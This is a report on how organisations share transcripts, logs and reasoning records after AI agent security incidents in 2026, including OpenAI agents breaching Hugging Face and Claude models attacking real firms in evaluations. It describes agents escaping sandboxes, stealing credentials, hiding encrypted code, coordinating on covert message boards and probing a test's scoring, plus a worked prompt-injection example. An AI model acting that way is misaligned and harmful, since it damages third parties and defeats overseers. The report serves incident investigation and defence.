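# Sharing transcripts and other forensic evidence between organisations after an AI security incident

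## What counts as evidence and what each record can show

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, sending commands to other software, reading the replies and choosing what to do next. When an agent enters a system without permission, or passes on data it should have kept private, the records of the event are split among several organisations. The company that built the model has some, the affected organisation has others, and a testing group or cloud provider may have more. Sharing forensic evidence means moving those records between organisations, or showing them to outsiders, to reconstruct the event. The practical need for this became clear in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts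 AI models and datasets.

An organisation that discovers such an intruder wants to know what it took, what it was, why it came and whether it has left. The organisation's own server logs are often enough to establish what the intruder took. They identify the intruder only by an address and an account name, and the account may belong to someone whose password the intruder stole. The organisation can block access to its own systems, but to confirm that the intrusion is over, whoever runs the agents also has to check whether any are still working and whether any kept a stolen password.

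Action logs are weakest as evidence of motive. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions over five days in July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, as far as it could infer, the agent wanted to steal the solutions to the test it was taking. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked. If they are right, the action log alone suggested the wrong motive, probably because an intruder looking for the answers opens many of the same files as one looking for the scoring method.

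### Incidents and roles

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

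Authors disagree about which AI incidents count as security incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, reserves "security" for attacks on the AI system by malicious outsiders and uses "safety" for protecting outsiders from the AI system. By that definition, the July intrusion was a safety incident for OpenAI and an ordinary security incident for Hugging Face. Because an investigator needs much the same records either way, this report uses "AI security incident" for any event in which an AI agent reaches systems or data without authority, whether an attacker hijacked the agent or it left its task with no attacker involved.

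The developer is the company that built the model. An evaluator is an outside organisation that designs or runs tests on that model. The affected party is the organisation or person whose systems or data the agent reached. An independent investigator is an outsider who gets access to the evidence afterwards to reach their own conclusions. A security firm that helps the developer check its own account, as CrowdStrike did for OpenAI (2026), is an adviser, not an independent investigator. Everyday use also involves a deployer, a business that runs an agent on a model it did not build.

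Conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, assumes that a malicious actor attacks a system and that the system's operator is the victim. When an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks another organisation, the agent's operator is on the attacking side. That operator is an identifiable company, and it holds time-stamped transcripts of what the agent did, which victims of conventional attacks normally can't get from their attackers.

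### What a transcript contains

A transcript records one agent run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and the results returned. Some authors call it an agent trace. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a transcript contains. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and gave it a series of jobs. They saved an image of the disk after each job and compared successive images to see what each job had left behind. They call session transcripts the "single richest forensic artifact in the system".

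An agent's instructions include a system prompt, which the developer or deployer places ahead of every conversation, and the user's request, which follows it. Together they establish what the agent had permission to do. Sometimes they are enough to explain the misbehaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite a case from May 2025 in which a modified system prompt led xAI's Grok chatbot to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. But an agent reads much more than its instructions, and its context, the complete input at a given moment, may no longer exist when investigators look for it. OpenClaw assembles the context from memory files, notes and settings and does not keep the assembled version. Gruber and Hilgert could recover older versions of those files where the agent itself had read or edited them, but the transcript did not show changes the user had made by hand.

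Raw chain of thought is the unsummarised, unedited reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. It comes closer than any other record to showing why the model acted, but it is the part of a transcript that deployers are least likely to have. This is because OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider returns, and the providers of flagship models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries with an encrypted version of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert still found the summaries from one Gemini model informative. Like Ezell and colleagues, they warn that even the full reasoning text can omit what influenced the model.

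A tool call is a command or request that an agent sends to other software, recorded with the reply. OpenClaw records each call with an identifier, the tool's name and the exact arguments, and each reply with the same identifier, the output, a time and an error marker. An investigator can match these pairs to build a timeline of what the agent requested and what came back. The records can easily lack the identity behind a call and evidence of its effect. Pustozerova and colleagues want to know whether the agent acted with a particular user's permissions or under its own account, since that determines whether it bypassed an access control or used access that somebody had carelessly granted. As for the effect, a reply of "done" shows what the other system reported, but only that system's own logs can confirm it.

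### Records outside the transcript

The scaffold is the code around a model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and stores its records. It often includes filters on inputs and outputs. Any of these parts can fail on its own, so Ezell and colleagues recommend a log for each. Such logs can be short-lived. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, a period fixed in the code, so an owner who calls for help on the third day may find them gone. Losing them matters because they list tool calls separately from the transcript, and a call that appears only in the log suggests that someone has altered the transcript.

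Infrastructure logs are records made by servers, networks or accounts, independent of what the agent reports about itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company spotted the intrusion by correlating signals in its security telemetry, then ran AI analysis over more than 17,000 recorded events. The volume was far larger on OpenAI's side. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, Losey, a specialist in electronic evidence, cites the company's own figure of more than seven billion logs. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a "semantic gap", which volume makes worse: a log may record a click on a region of a page without recording that the button there read "approve". Clocks on different machines also differ, which matters when investigators need the order of two events to work out which caused the other.

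The messages and files that agents post are also evidence. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 of them from a shared message board. Losey rightly insists on keeping these separate from reasoning text, because a message is evidence that information was available to other agents, while a line of reasoning is evidence only of what one run produced. However, a message is weak evidence of who wrote it. Losey quotes an agent's remark that anyone could post under any name, so to identify the run that wrote a message, an investigator has to find the tool call that posted it.

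If the agent was taking a test, the scoring code is also evidence. In the July incident, the agents had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove they had broken into a target program. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they held back because they assumed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The assumption appears throughout the transcripts, but nothing in them could have corrected it. METR also reports that some tasks were accidentally impossible, which an investigator can learn only by examining the test itself.

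The model is a different kind of evidence because an investigator can run it again. This requires the exact version and the same surrounding software, and even then it doesn't replay the event. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. A request for a reminder, for example, might produce a scheduled job or an edit to a text file. They attribute this to random sampling in the model, small differences in the assembled context, and outside services that give different replies at different times. Re-running the model can therefore show how readily it does something under given conditions, but not what it did during the incident.

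Training records can help explain why a model behaved as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need, among other things, automated searches of the training data for how often similar behaviour occurred there. METR would also like ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. Without such tests, an explanation based on training usually remains a guess. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but it could say only that together they "may have played a part".

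Finally, staff can explain how a test was meant to work, who noticed what, and how the files investigators are examining were selected. METR went back to OpenAI for two days partly to clarify how the company had constructed its datasets. Staff may misremember, and their employer's interests may influence what they say.

| Record | Who normally holds it | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
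|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and system prompt | Deployer or developer; the evaluator in an outside test | What the agent had permission to do | What else it read, or how it interpreted its orders |
| Raw chain of thought | Developer; others often get a summary | The plan and reasons that the model wrote down | Influences that the model left out |
| Tool calls and replies | Whoever runs the scaffold | What the agent requested and what came back | The real effect on the other system |
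| Scaffold records | Whoever runs the scaffold, sometimes only for hours | Whether a filter ran, and what it let through | Why the model produced what the filter saw |
| Infrastructure logs, agent's side | Developer or deployer, and its cloud provider | Which machine, account and run the traffic came from | What happened inside the affected party's network |
| Infrastructure logs, affected party's side | Affected party and its hosting companies | Which systems and data the intruder reached, and when | Which model acted, and why |
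| Files and messages left behind | Owner of the storage where they lie | What one run made available to another | Who wrote them, unless a transcript matches |
| Scoring code of a test | Evaluator, or the developer if it ran the test | What the test in fact rewarded | What the agent took the test to reward |
| The model, for re-running | Developer, unless the model is public | How often the behaviour recurs under set conditions | What happened in the original run |
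| Training records | Developer | Whether similar behaviour occurred or earned reward in training | That training caused one particular act |
| Staff interviews | Employees of the organisations involved | What people intended, knew and decided | Events that nobody noticed |

### Matching causes to records

Records are only useful to someone who knows the competing explanations for an incident. Ezell and colleagues offer a scheme for identifying them, based partly on aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back to conditions in the cockpit and then to the airline's practices. The scheme sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

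- System factors are properties that the agent carries from one use to the next. They include training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- Contextual factors belong to the occasion: a vague or contradictory task, a broken or over-powerful tool, and information that is missing, false or malicious.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did with all this. It may overlook something (observation), misread it (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or botch a sound plan (action execution).

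The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, and the other two groups help explain why it occurred. The labels serve to generate hypotheses, and Ezell and colleagues say explicitly that the labels do not imply a human-like mind.

Investigators then test the hypotheses against three kinds of information. Activity logs, which include the transcript, cover every input and output of the model and of each scaffold component. System documentation and access covers design documents, records of what changed between versions and, in serious cases, the chance to run or inspect the model. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what access it required and what state it was in. Ezell and colleagues tabulate which items bear on which group of causes. Details about tools bear only on contextual factors, and design documents only on system factors. Identifying cognitive errors requires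 either the model's reasoning, responses and actions, with the attached times and identifiers, or re-running the model with the original settings. An investigator who has neither the transcript nor the model can therefore learn a good deal about contextual and system factors but very little about cognitive errors.

The scheme dates from August 2025 and was designed mostly for a single agent serving a user. Pustozerova and colleagues add records needed for later cases: everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the chain of delegation from person to agent to sub-agent, and all messages between agents. They also distinguish the freedom an agent had by design from the freedom it exercised at the time, because the design document is the same whether a person checks each step before approving it or clicks "approve" without looking.

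None of this means that everything goes into the report. An incident report is an account that someone writes about the event, and the underlying evidence is the set of records that the account rests on. Ezell and colleagues would put the following in a report by default:

- redacted activity logs, or the non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident
- the exact model and system version, with links to public documentation
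- harmless run settings, such as the random seed
- a basic description of each tool: its version, what it lets an agent do, what access it requires and what it collects about users

The developer or deployer would keep the rest and give it to investigators on request: complete logs for every component, training and design documents, change records, and the details of each exchange with a tool, including how the agent obtained access. For the most serious incidents, investigators would also have supervised access to the model.

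A published report can contain much less than the evidence behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI published 37 pages on the July incident and METR and Redwood published 91. On METR's side alone, there were some 1,300 very long transcripts. Pustozerova and colleagues give a reason for leaving some evidence out of public reports. If the law requires a company to publish what it logged, an attacker can provoke an incident just to expose confidential material.

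Evidence reserved for investigators is useful only if it is kept long enough for them to examine it. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, it kept nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set a default retention period and extend it once an inquiry looks likely. European law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues observe that it names no specific fields for tool calls or memory changes, and that a slow compromise may be discovered after that period ends.

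### A leaked customer file

Suppose a small insurance broker runs an agent, on another company's model, to sort its inbox and answer routine questions. The agent's mail account sends a spreadsheet of 4,000 customers to an outside address. The broker finds that an email received an hour earlier contained a hidden instruction for any AI reader to forward the file. It suspects a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in material that an agent reads in the hope that the agent will obey it. That is a good guess, but several other explanations would also account for the sent email.

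The first check is whether the agent sent the message. The mail server's log shows when the message left the account, and if the agent sent it, the transcript should contain a tool call at the same time. If the call is missing and the login came from an unfamiliar address, someone using a stolen password is a more likely sender than the agent, and the concealed line may be a coincidence. A missing call could also mean that someone tampered with the transcript, which the scaffold's runtime log might reveal.

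If the call is there, a clerk may have asked the agent to send the customer list to the firm's auditor. The user's instructions will show any such request, and the address-book tool's reply will show whether the tool supplied a wrong address (a contextual factor) or the agent miscopied a right one (an error of action execution). If nobody asked for the file, and the tool calls show the agent opening the strange email just before it fetched the spreadsheet, the concealed line is again the suspected cause. The sequence alone doesn't prove that the line caused the agent to send the file, but running the same model on the same inbox many times, with and without the line, comes much closer to proving it.

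Other records can help explain why nothing prevented the incident. The filter's log will show whether the filter scanned the email and let it through or never ran, and the change record will show whether last week's update switched the filter off. These are system factors. The tool permissions may show that an agent deployed to sort mail could open the whole customer database, which is a contextual factor and perhaps the easiest one to fix.

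The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are that the agent mistook the concealed line for a request from the broker, which is a failure of understanding, and that it recognised the line as a stranger's but followed it anyway, which is a failure of decision-making. Both leave identical tool calls and mail logs. Clearer marking of outside text might fix the misunderstanding, but an agent that knowingly obeys strangers probably needs retraining. Only the reasoning text can directly show which failure occurred, and a summary of it might have blurred or omitted the sentence that matters. If the previous version of the model leaks the file in 2 out of 200 runs and the current one in 90 out of 200, the developer also has a reason to look at what changed in training.

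The broker can do most of the early work itself if it acts before its logs expire. It has to ask the developer for the raw reasoning and the training history. The developer may have deleted the raw reasoning, and nothing in the broker's contract requires the developer to discuss the training history. The 4,000 customers have none of these records.

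## Who held the records in the incidents of 2026

The insurance broker knew whose agent had sent the file. The organisations that AI agents broke into during 2026 usually knew less at first, and at least two had not noticed the break-in. The cases can be compared by who noticed the break-in, who held the transcripts, when the affected party heard about it, and what information it received.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

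In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, and an internal service fetched software packages for them. On 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to use a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store material behind the exercises. They found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which they used as their base. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took more credentials, private test data and four private code repositories.

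Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but not immediately. Several layers of defence produced signals during the attack, but the alerts stayed at too low a priority and nobody connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze of the company's fullest account. The security team cut the intruder's network access on 13 July.

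When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had called in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement. It did not know whose agent had carried out the intrusion, or whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody can download. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

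OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July concerned agents' activity on its internal systems. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

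Two credentials, a network name and an account name were enough to connect the investigations without a transcript. Hugging Face's half of the matching evidence was not enough by itself, because a network name in an attacker's traffic can belong to another victim rather than the source.

OpenAI had the fuller records all along, and they contained a growing number of warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They took the service offline and preserved its storage, but OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI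 concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

After 20 July the two companies worked together. OpenAI arranged the review by METR and Redwood Research, and Hugging Face has since asked for the transcripts.

### What Hugging Face could rebuild

On 27 July Hugging Face published its timeline, which sorts the roughly 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The timeline can start two days before the agents got into Hugging Face because it is based mainly on the agents' own logs. In the passage that Schneier on Security reproduces, the company explains that it retrieved some of these logs from the hijacked program at Modal while it was fighting off the intrusion, then matched them against its own platform's records. The company was partly lucky to get them. If the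 agents had deleted the logs, or worked from a machine that Hugging Face could not reach, it would have had only its own records.

The logs were hard to read even once Hugging Face had them. The agents had split much of their material into pieces and encrypted it. By noze's account, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many exposed secrets as the company found after it reproduced the agents' key. Even then, it could decipher most but not all of the encrypted material. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as calling reconstruction by hand "impractical". Some 7,700 of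 the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July, and the few that succeeded were mixed in with thousands that failed.

The reconstruction missed much of the activity. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", but METR and Redwood later estimated that about 1,200 agents were involved, in separate sandboxes. The timeline begins on 9 July, but OpenAI's records show agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May. On 26 May, agents built a relay on Hugging Face's platform to reach other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in, but Hugging Face, which hosts the public's software, would presumably still want to know that its platform had been used as a relay.

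The stolen data is another example. On 12 July an agent copied a private file of 731 megabytes to the base at Modal, and a few hours later an agent moved it into OpenAI's own environment. Hugging Face could see from its logs that the file had left, but not where copies ended up or whether anyone had deleted them. It was also not certain what it had lost. In the text on Schneier on Security, it writes only that the names and files of five datasets "suggest a connection" to the test's challenges and solutions. A differently worded copy of the timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes the datasets outright as challenge solutions.

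OpenAI's records also seem to have gaps. According to noze's summary, the agents were running commands with full administrator rights at the Modal base from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events puts the first command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. Perhaps the two companies mean different things by "first". But OpenAI also records an agent posting full instructions for taking over the program at 03:32, which makes Hugging Face's earlier time quite believable. If that time is right, Hugging Face had better evidence than OpenAI of what OpenAI's agents did during those several hours.

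### Breaches that only the transcripts revealed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking abilities for AI developers. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although the prompt said it had none.

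In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One was a scanner at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to continue the attack. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

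Anthropic sent notice to Irregular and to all three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything. Without the review, those two might never have learned of the breaches. The earliest incidents dated from April, and any traces on the two organisations' own servers were getting older.

The affected organisations received notice and help with repairs. The people who run the Python library received indicators of compromise, which are technical signs, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that let others search their systems for the same intruder. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript from the malicious-package run. It held back the others to protect the organisations concerned and was discussing an outside review with METR. Its post does not mention whether anyone told the owners of the other 14 systems that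 ran the package. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, also in an evaluation built by the same partner.

Anthropic had the evidence for months without looking at it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. With only six such runs in 141,006, a random 5% sample, for example, would have had roughly a three in four chance of missing them all.

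### One victim, several developers

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic's notice, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also gone out of bounds in its tests. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, then found credentials and used them on the same site. OpenAI's account relied on Irregular's investigation, which was still under way. Meta and Google have also had cases in Irregular's tests.

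Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* names no customers, but it traces all the public disclosures after Anthropic's to the same scenario, about a dishonest employee at an invented firm. Irregular's engineers had checked the firm's name but missed a little-known real domain that matched it. In a small fraction of runs, models from several developers attacked that domain.

Irregular says the site lacked several common security practices, so the domain's owner may not have had good logs. Any logs it kept would show a handful of similar break-ins without naming a developer. Each developer can explain only its own model's runs. Only Irregular was in a position to see all of them. It published after its customers had made their statements, which it says was out of respect for their processes. It reports that the affected parties were notified but does not give a date.

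### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, detected its own incident. On 25 July it started an exercise in which agents had to break into a set of simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. On 28 July its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August.

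OpenAI relays the institute's findings in the same post of 4 August. Two of the 19 events outside the permitted limits involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in these tests.

The records of one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two events were split between two models' transcripts. The model used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The token was for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A transcript from OpenAI's model would show it picking up the token, but the record of how the token got there is in the other agent's transcript. The institute ran both models, so it was in the best position to put the two together. OpenAI's post does not cover whether or when the outside services learned that agents had been opening accounts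 with them.

Other evaluators have started to check their own tests. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations.

### How long the affected parties waited

The incidents also affected governments. An AI agent reportedly gained access on 18 June to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays out the country's public health insurance, and the government learned of it on 10 September. In the United States, an outside research group, Transluce, detected agents on government websites. An outside group may be able to establish that an agent visited a site, but it would still have to ask the developer which run it was and what the agent was trying to do.

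The intervals below are in days. A dash stands for a date that none of the accounts above gives.

| Case | Act | Discovery | Notice to affected party | Act to discovery | Act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July (first access) | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | At most 2 (Hugging Face); 9 (OpenAI) | 9 |
| Claude in Irregular's tests, earliest incident | April, day not given | 24 July | 27 July; one of the three organisations still out of reach on 30 July | 85–114 | 88–117 |
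| Fourth Claude incident | – | – | – (public on 9 September) | – | – |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | – | – (OpenAI told on 29 July) | – | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | – (OpenAI told on 3 August) | 0–3 | – |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | 84 |

Where both dates are known, notice came soon after discovery, on the same day for Hugging Face and three days later for the first Claude incidents. Most of the delay came before anyone at the developer had searched the relevant records. This suggests that these organisations would have learned of the incidents only a few days sooner under a rule requiring prompt notice, and that the victims of the April incidents would have learned months sooner if transcripts had been searched earlier. The Medicare case could support the opposite conclusion, depending on when someone first discovered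 the access.

### When an evaluator runs the test

Testing by an outside evaluator tends to split the evidence about a single run between the evaluator and the developer. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, while the evaluator's scaffold sends it instructions and carries out its tool calls inside the test environment. The evaluator can therefore record every command, every reply and all the network traffic, but may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. The developer can keep the raw chain of thought and the text sent back to the model, but normally cannot see the traffic leaving the test environment.

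Either the developer's transcripts or the tester's monitoring can reveal a breach that the other organisation missed. Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts after Irregular's monitoring had missed them, whereas the UK institute's network monitoring caught an incident that OpenAI learned of only when the institute told it. Irregular reasonably explains that its logs were of little help because nearly everything in a hacking test looks like an attack, so ordinary security tools flag the behaviour the test is meant to produce. The real breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

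Network logs cannot establish whether a model knew that its target was real. Anthropic read the model's reasoning and found that in all four of Opus 4.7's runs, it eventually recognised the system as real and carried on, twice after persuading itself that the real company must be part of the exercise. Irregular, writing about the same scenario, does not think it reveals anything notable about any particular model's behaviour, because most leading models could have exploited such a weak site. That is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't address what a model does once it has realised its mistake.

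Transcripts are also incomplete. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets. Its transcript should contain the commands that started the scan and any output that came back, but a full list of the addresses it contacted is more likely to be in the network logs. Anyone who wanted to warn all the owners would need that list.

The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. Irregular says the model's instructions gave the internal addresses for the target, and that nothing told it to go to the real domain. Both statements can be true, and the opening lines of a transcript would show how clear the boundary was. Outsiders have only the two summaries, each written by a company with some interest in who is blamed.

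Contracts could settle in advance which records each organisation keeps and whom it must notify. The statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular quote no contract term on how long either side must keep its records, or how soon it must notify the other side or a breached organisation. In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. The list covers isolation, checks before each test, explicit limits in the prompt, and live monitoring that alerts a person and ends the run. The published list includes nothing on keeping logs or notifying victims. OpenAI has promised to review its outside testing and establish clearer notification and escalation processes. Irregular wants companies to agree, before the next incident, on a framework for sharing transcripts.

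Short retention periods may be the more urgent problem. The April runs came to light in late July only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. They would have been deleted by the end of May under the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues reported for the company's business customers in 2025.

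## The case for publishing the transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' transcripts. People who want developers to publish transcripts after a serious incident give three reasons: defenders need the detail to search their own systems, researchers need the agents' reasoning to learn why the incident happened, and outsiders need raw records to check the company's account of itself. Advocates often treat these reasons as one, although each supports releasing different records.

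### What Delangue asked for

Delangue made his request on X after meeting OpenAI executives. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wanted OpenAI to release details of the hack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. TechSpot reports that he asked for complete traces of the models' activity, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, writes that he asked for "redacted" traces. Both could be right if he meant traces of every run with the sensitive passages removed.

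Delangue explained the request on television on 2 August. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he describes a trace as what the engineers asked the agents to do, followed by the steps the agents took. He thinks "we should be able to see" traces to work out whether a person, the system or the AI made the mistake. He argues for openness more generally because "that's how we learn, that's how we understand the technology". Hugging Face makes its money from openly shared models, so this position suits it commercially. But Delangue was also speaking for an affected party that had only its own half of the evidence.

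In the same interview he called for "mandatory disclosures" of cyberattacks by agents. That is a much weaker demand than requiring companies to publish transcripts, because a company could disclose an attack in one paragraph. On CBS he used the word "mandatory" only for disclosure. By 26 August, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* was reporting that he wanted the law to require companies to publish traces. He may have hardened his position during August, or The Next Web may have merged his two demands.

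According to TechSpot, some security researchers blame human error, specifically OpenAI's failure to properly isolate a test environment. If they are right, the case for an industry-wide response is weaker. Delangue more or less agrees about the error, telling CBS that engineers had built an autonomous system and made some mistakes. He wants the traces partly to find out what those mistakes were. If the problem was poor isolation, though, the configuration records would probably be more informative than anything the agents wrote.

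### What has come out since

At the end of July OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not publicly agreed to release the agent traces or provide the computing power that Hugging Face's CEO had asked for (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, quoted none of the agents' reasoning, but METR's report, published the same day, quoted some. On 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) calls the first reports under a new disclosure framework. Four days later Fortune published an article about the notes that rogue agents leave (Garfinkle, 2026, *'Be transparent only if asked'*), so at least some of the agents' writing had reached the press. As of early October, OpenAI does not appear to have published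 the full transcripts of the July runs.

Outsiders have published far more raw material. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presents about 18,000 posts on public sites, mostly an obscure German-language wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. On 25 September Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* released a redacted set of more than 80,000 pieces of attack code, which its researchers had reassembled from links the agents created during the July intrusion. Both collections lack the agents' instructions and reasoning, so they are not transcripts, but they give some idea of what happens when anyone can read the raw records of an incident.

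### Searching for the same intruder

Ticong writes that until an agent's operator shares its records, the target may have to replace credentials or rebuild systems based on incomplete evidence, and may not know what to tell its customers.

Defenders have an urgent but fairly limited need. They want a list of what the agents took and indicators of compromise they can use to search for related activity. Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their investigations in July using such details, without needing to know the agents' reasoning.

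Defenders preparing for the next attack could also use the agents' commands and files. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media by a security vendor, describes how the vendor recovered 510 of the 544 files that its monitoring had catalogued in two public repositories used by the agents. The files include the agents' tools and the output of their commands, and the vendor argues that defenders do better with "concrete artifacts instead of reconstruction". That is a reason to share commands and files, even with organisations that no agent has attacked, but it doesn't justify sharing the agents' reasoning.

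The main reply is that a developer can send all this privately to whoever needs it, and sooner, because it doesn't have to prepare long transcripts for the public first. This works for victims that the developer has identified and briefed fully. Hugging Face had been working with OpenAI since 20 July but did not learn of the list of links until the Swarm traces researchers reported it on 21 September. The practical damage seems small, because Hugging Face already had copies of the attack code and had revoked its access keys in July. Still, links containing those keys and other sensitive data had been open to anyone for more than two months.

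Organisations that the developer has not contacted are in a worse position. Three of the Swarm traces researchers work at Parse, a startup, and learned only on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that reviewing the cases and notifying affected third parties would "take months". Organisations still waiting to be notified can search their systems now only if the indicators are public.

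A public list of indicators would therefore deal with most of the failure, and publishing the transcripts as well would risk exposing attack methods. But the list would depend on how well the developer had searched its own records. This is a weakness because the agents encoded their code in hundreds of different ways, and outsiders spent two weeks writing programs to decode it. Delangue told Forlini in August that he was "not really sure" why leading developers don't analyse their agents' logs, which he considers basic monitoring. A duty to publish after an incident would not by itself fix this lack of analysis, because somebody has to find the incident first.

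### Learning why the agents did it

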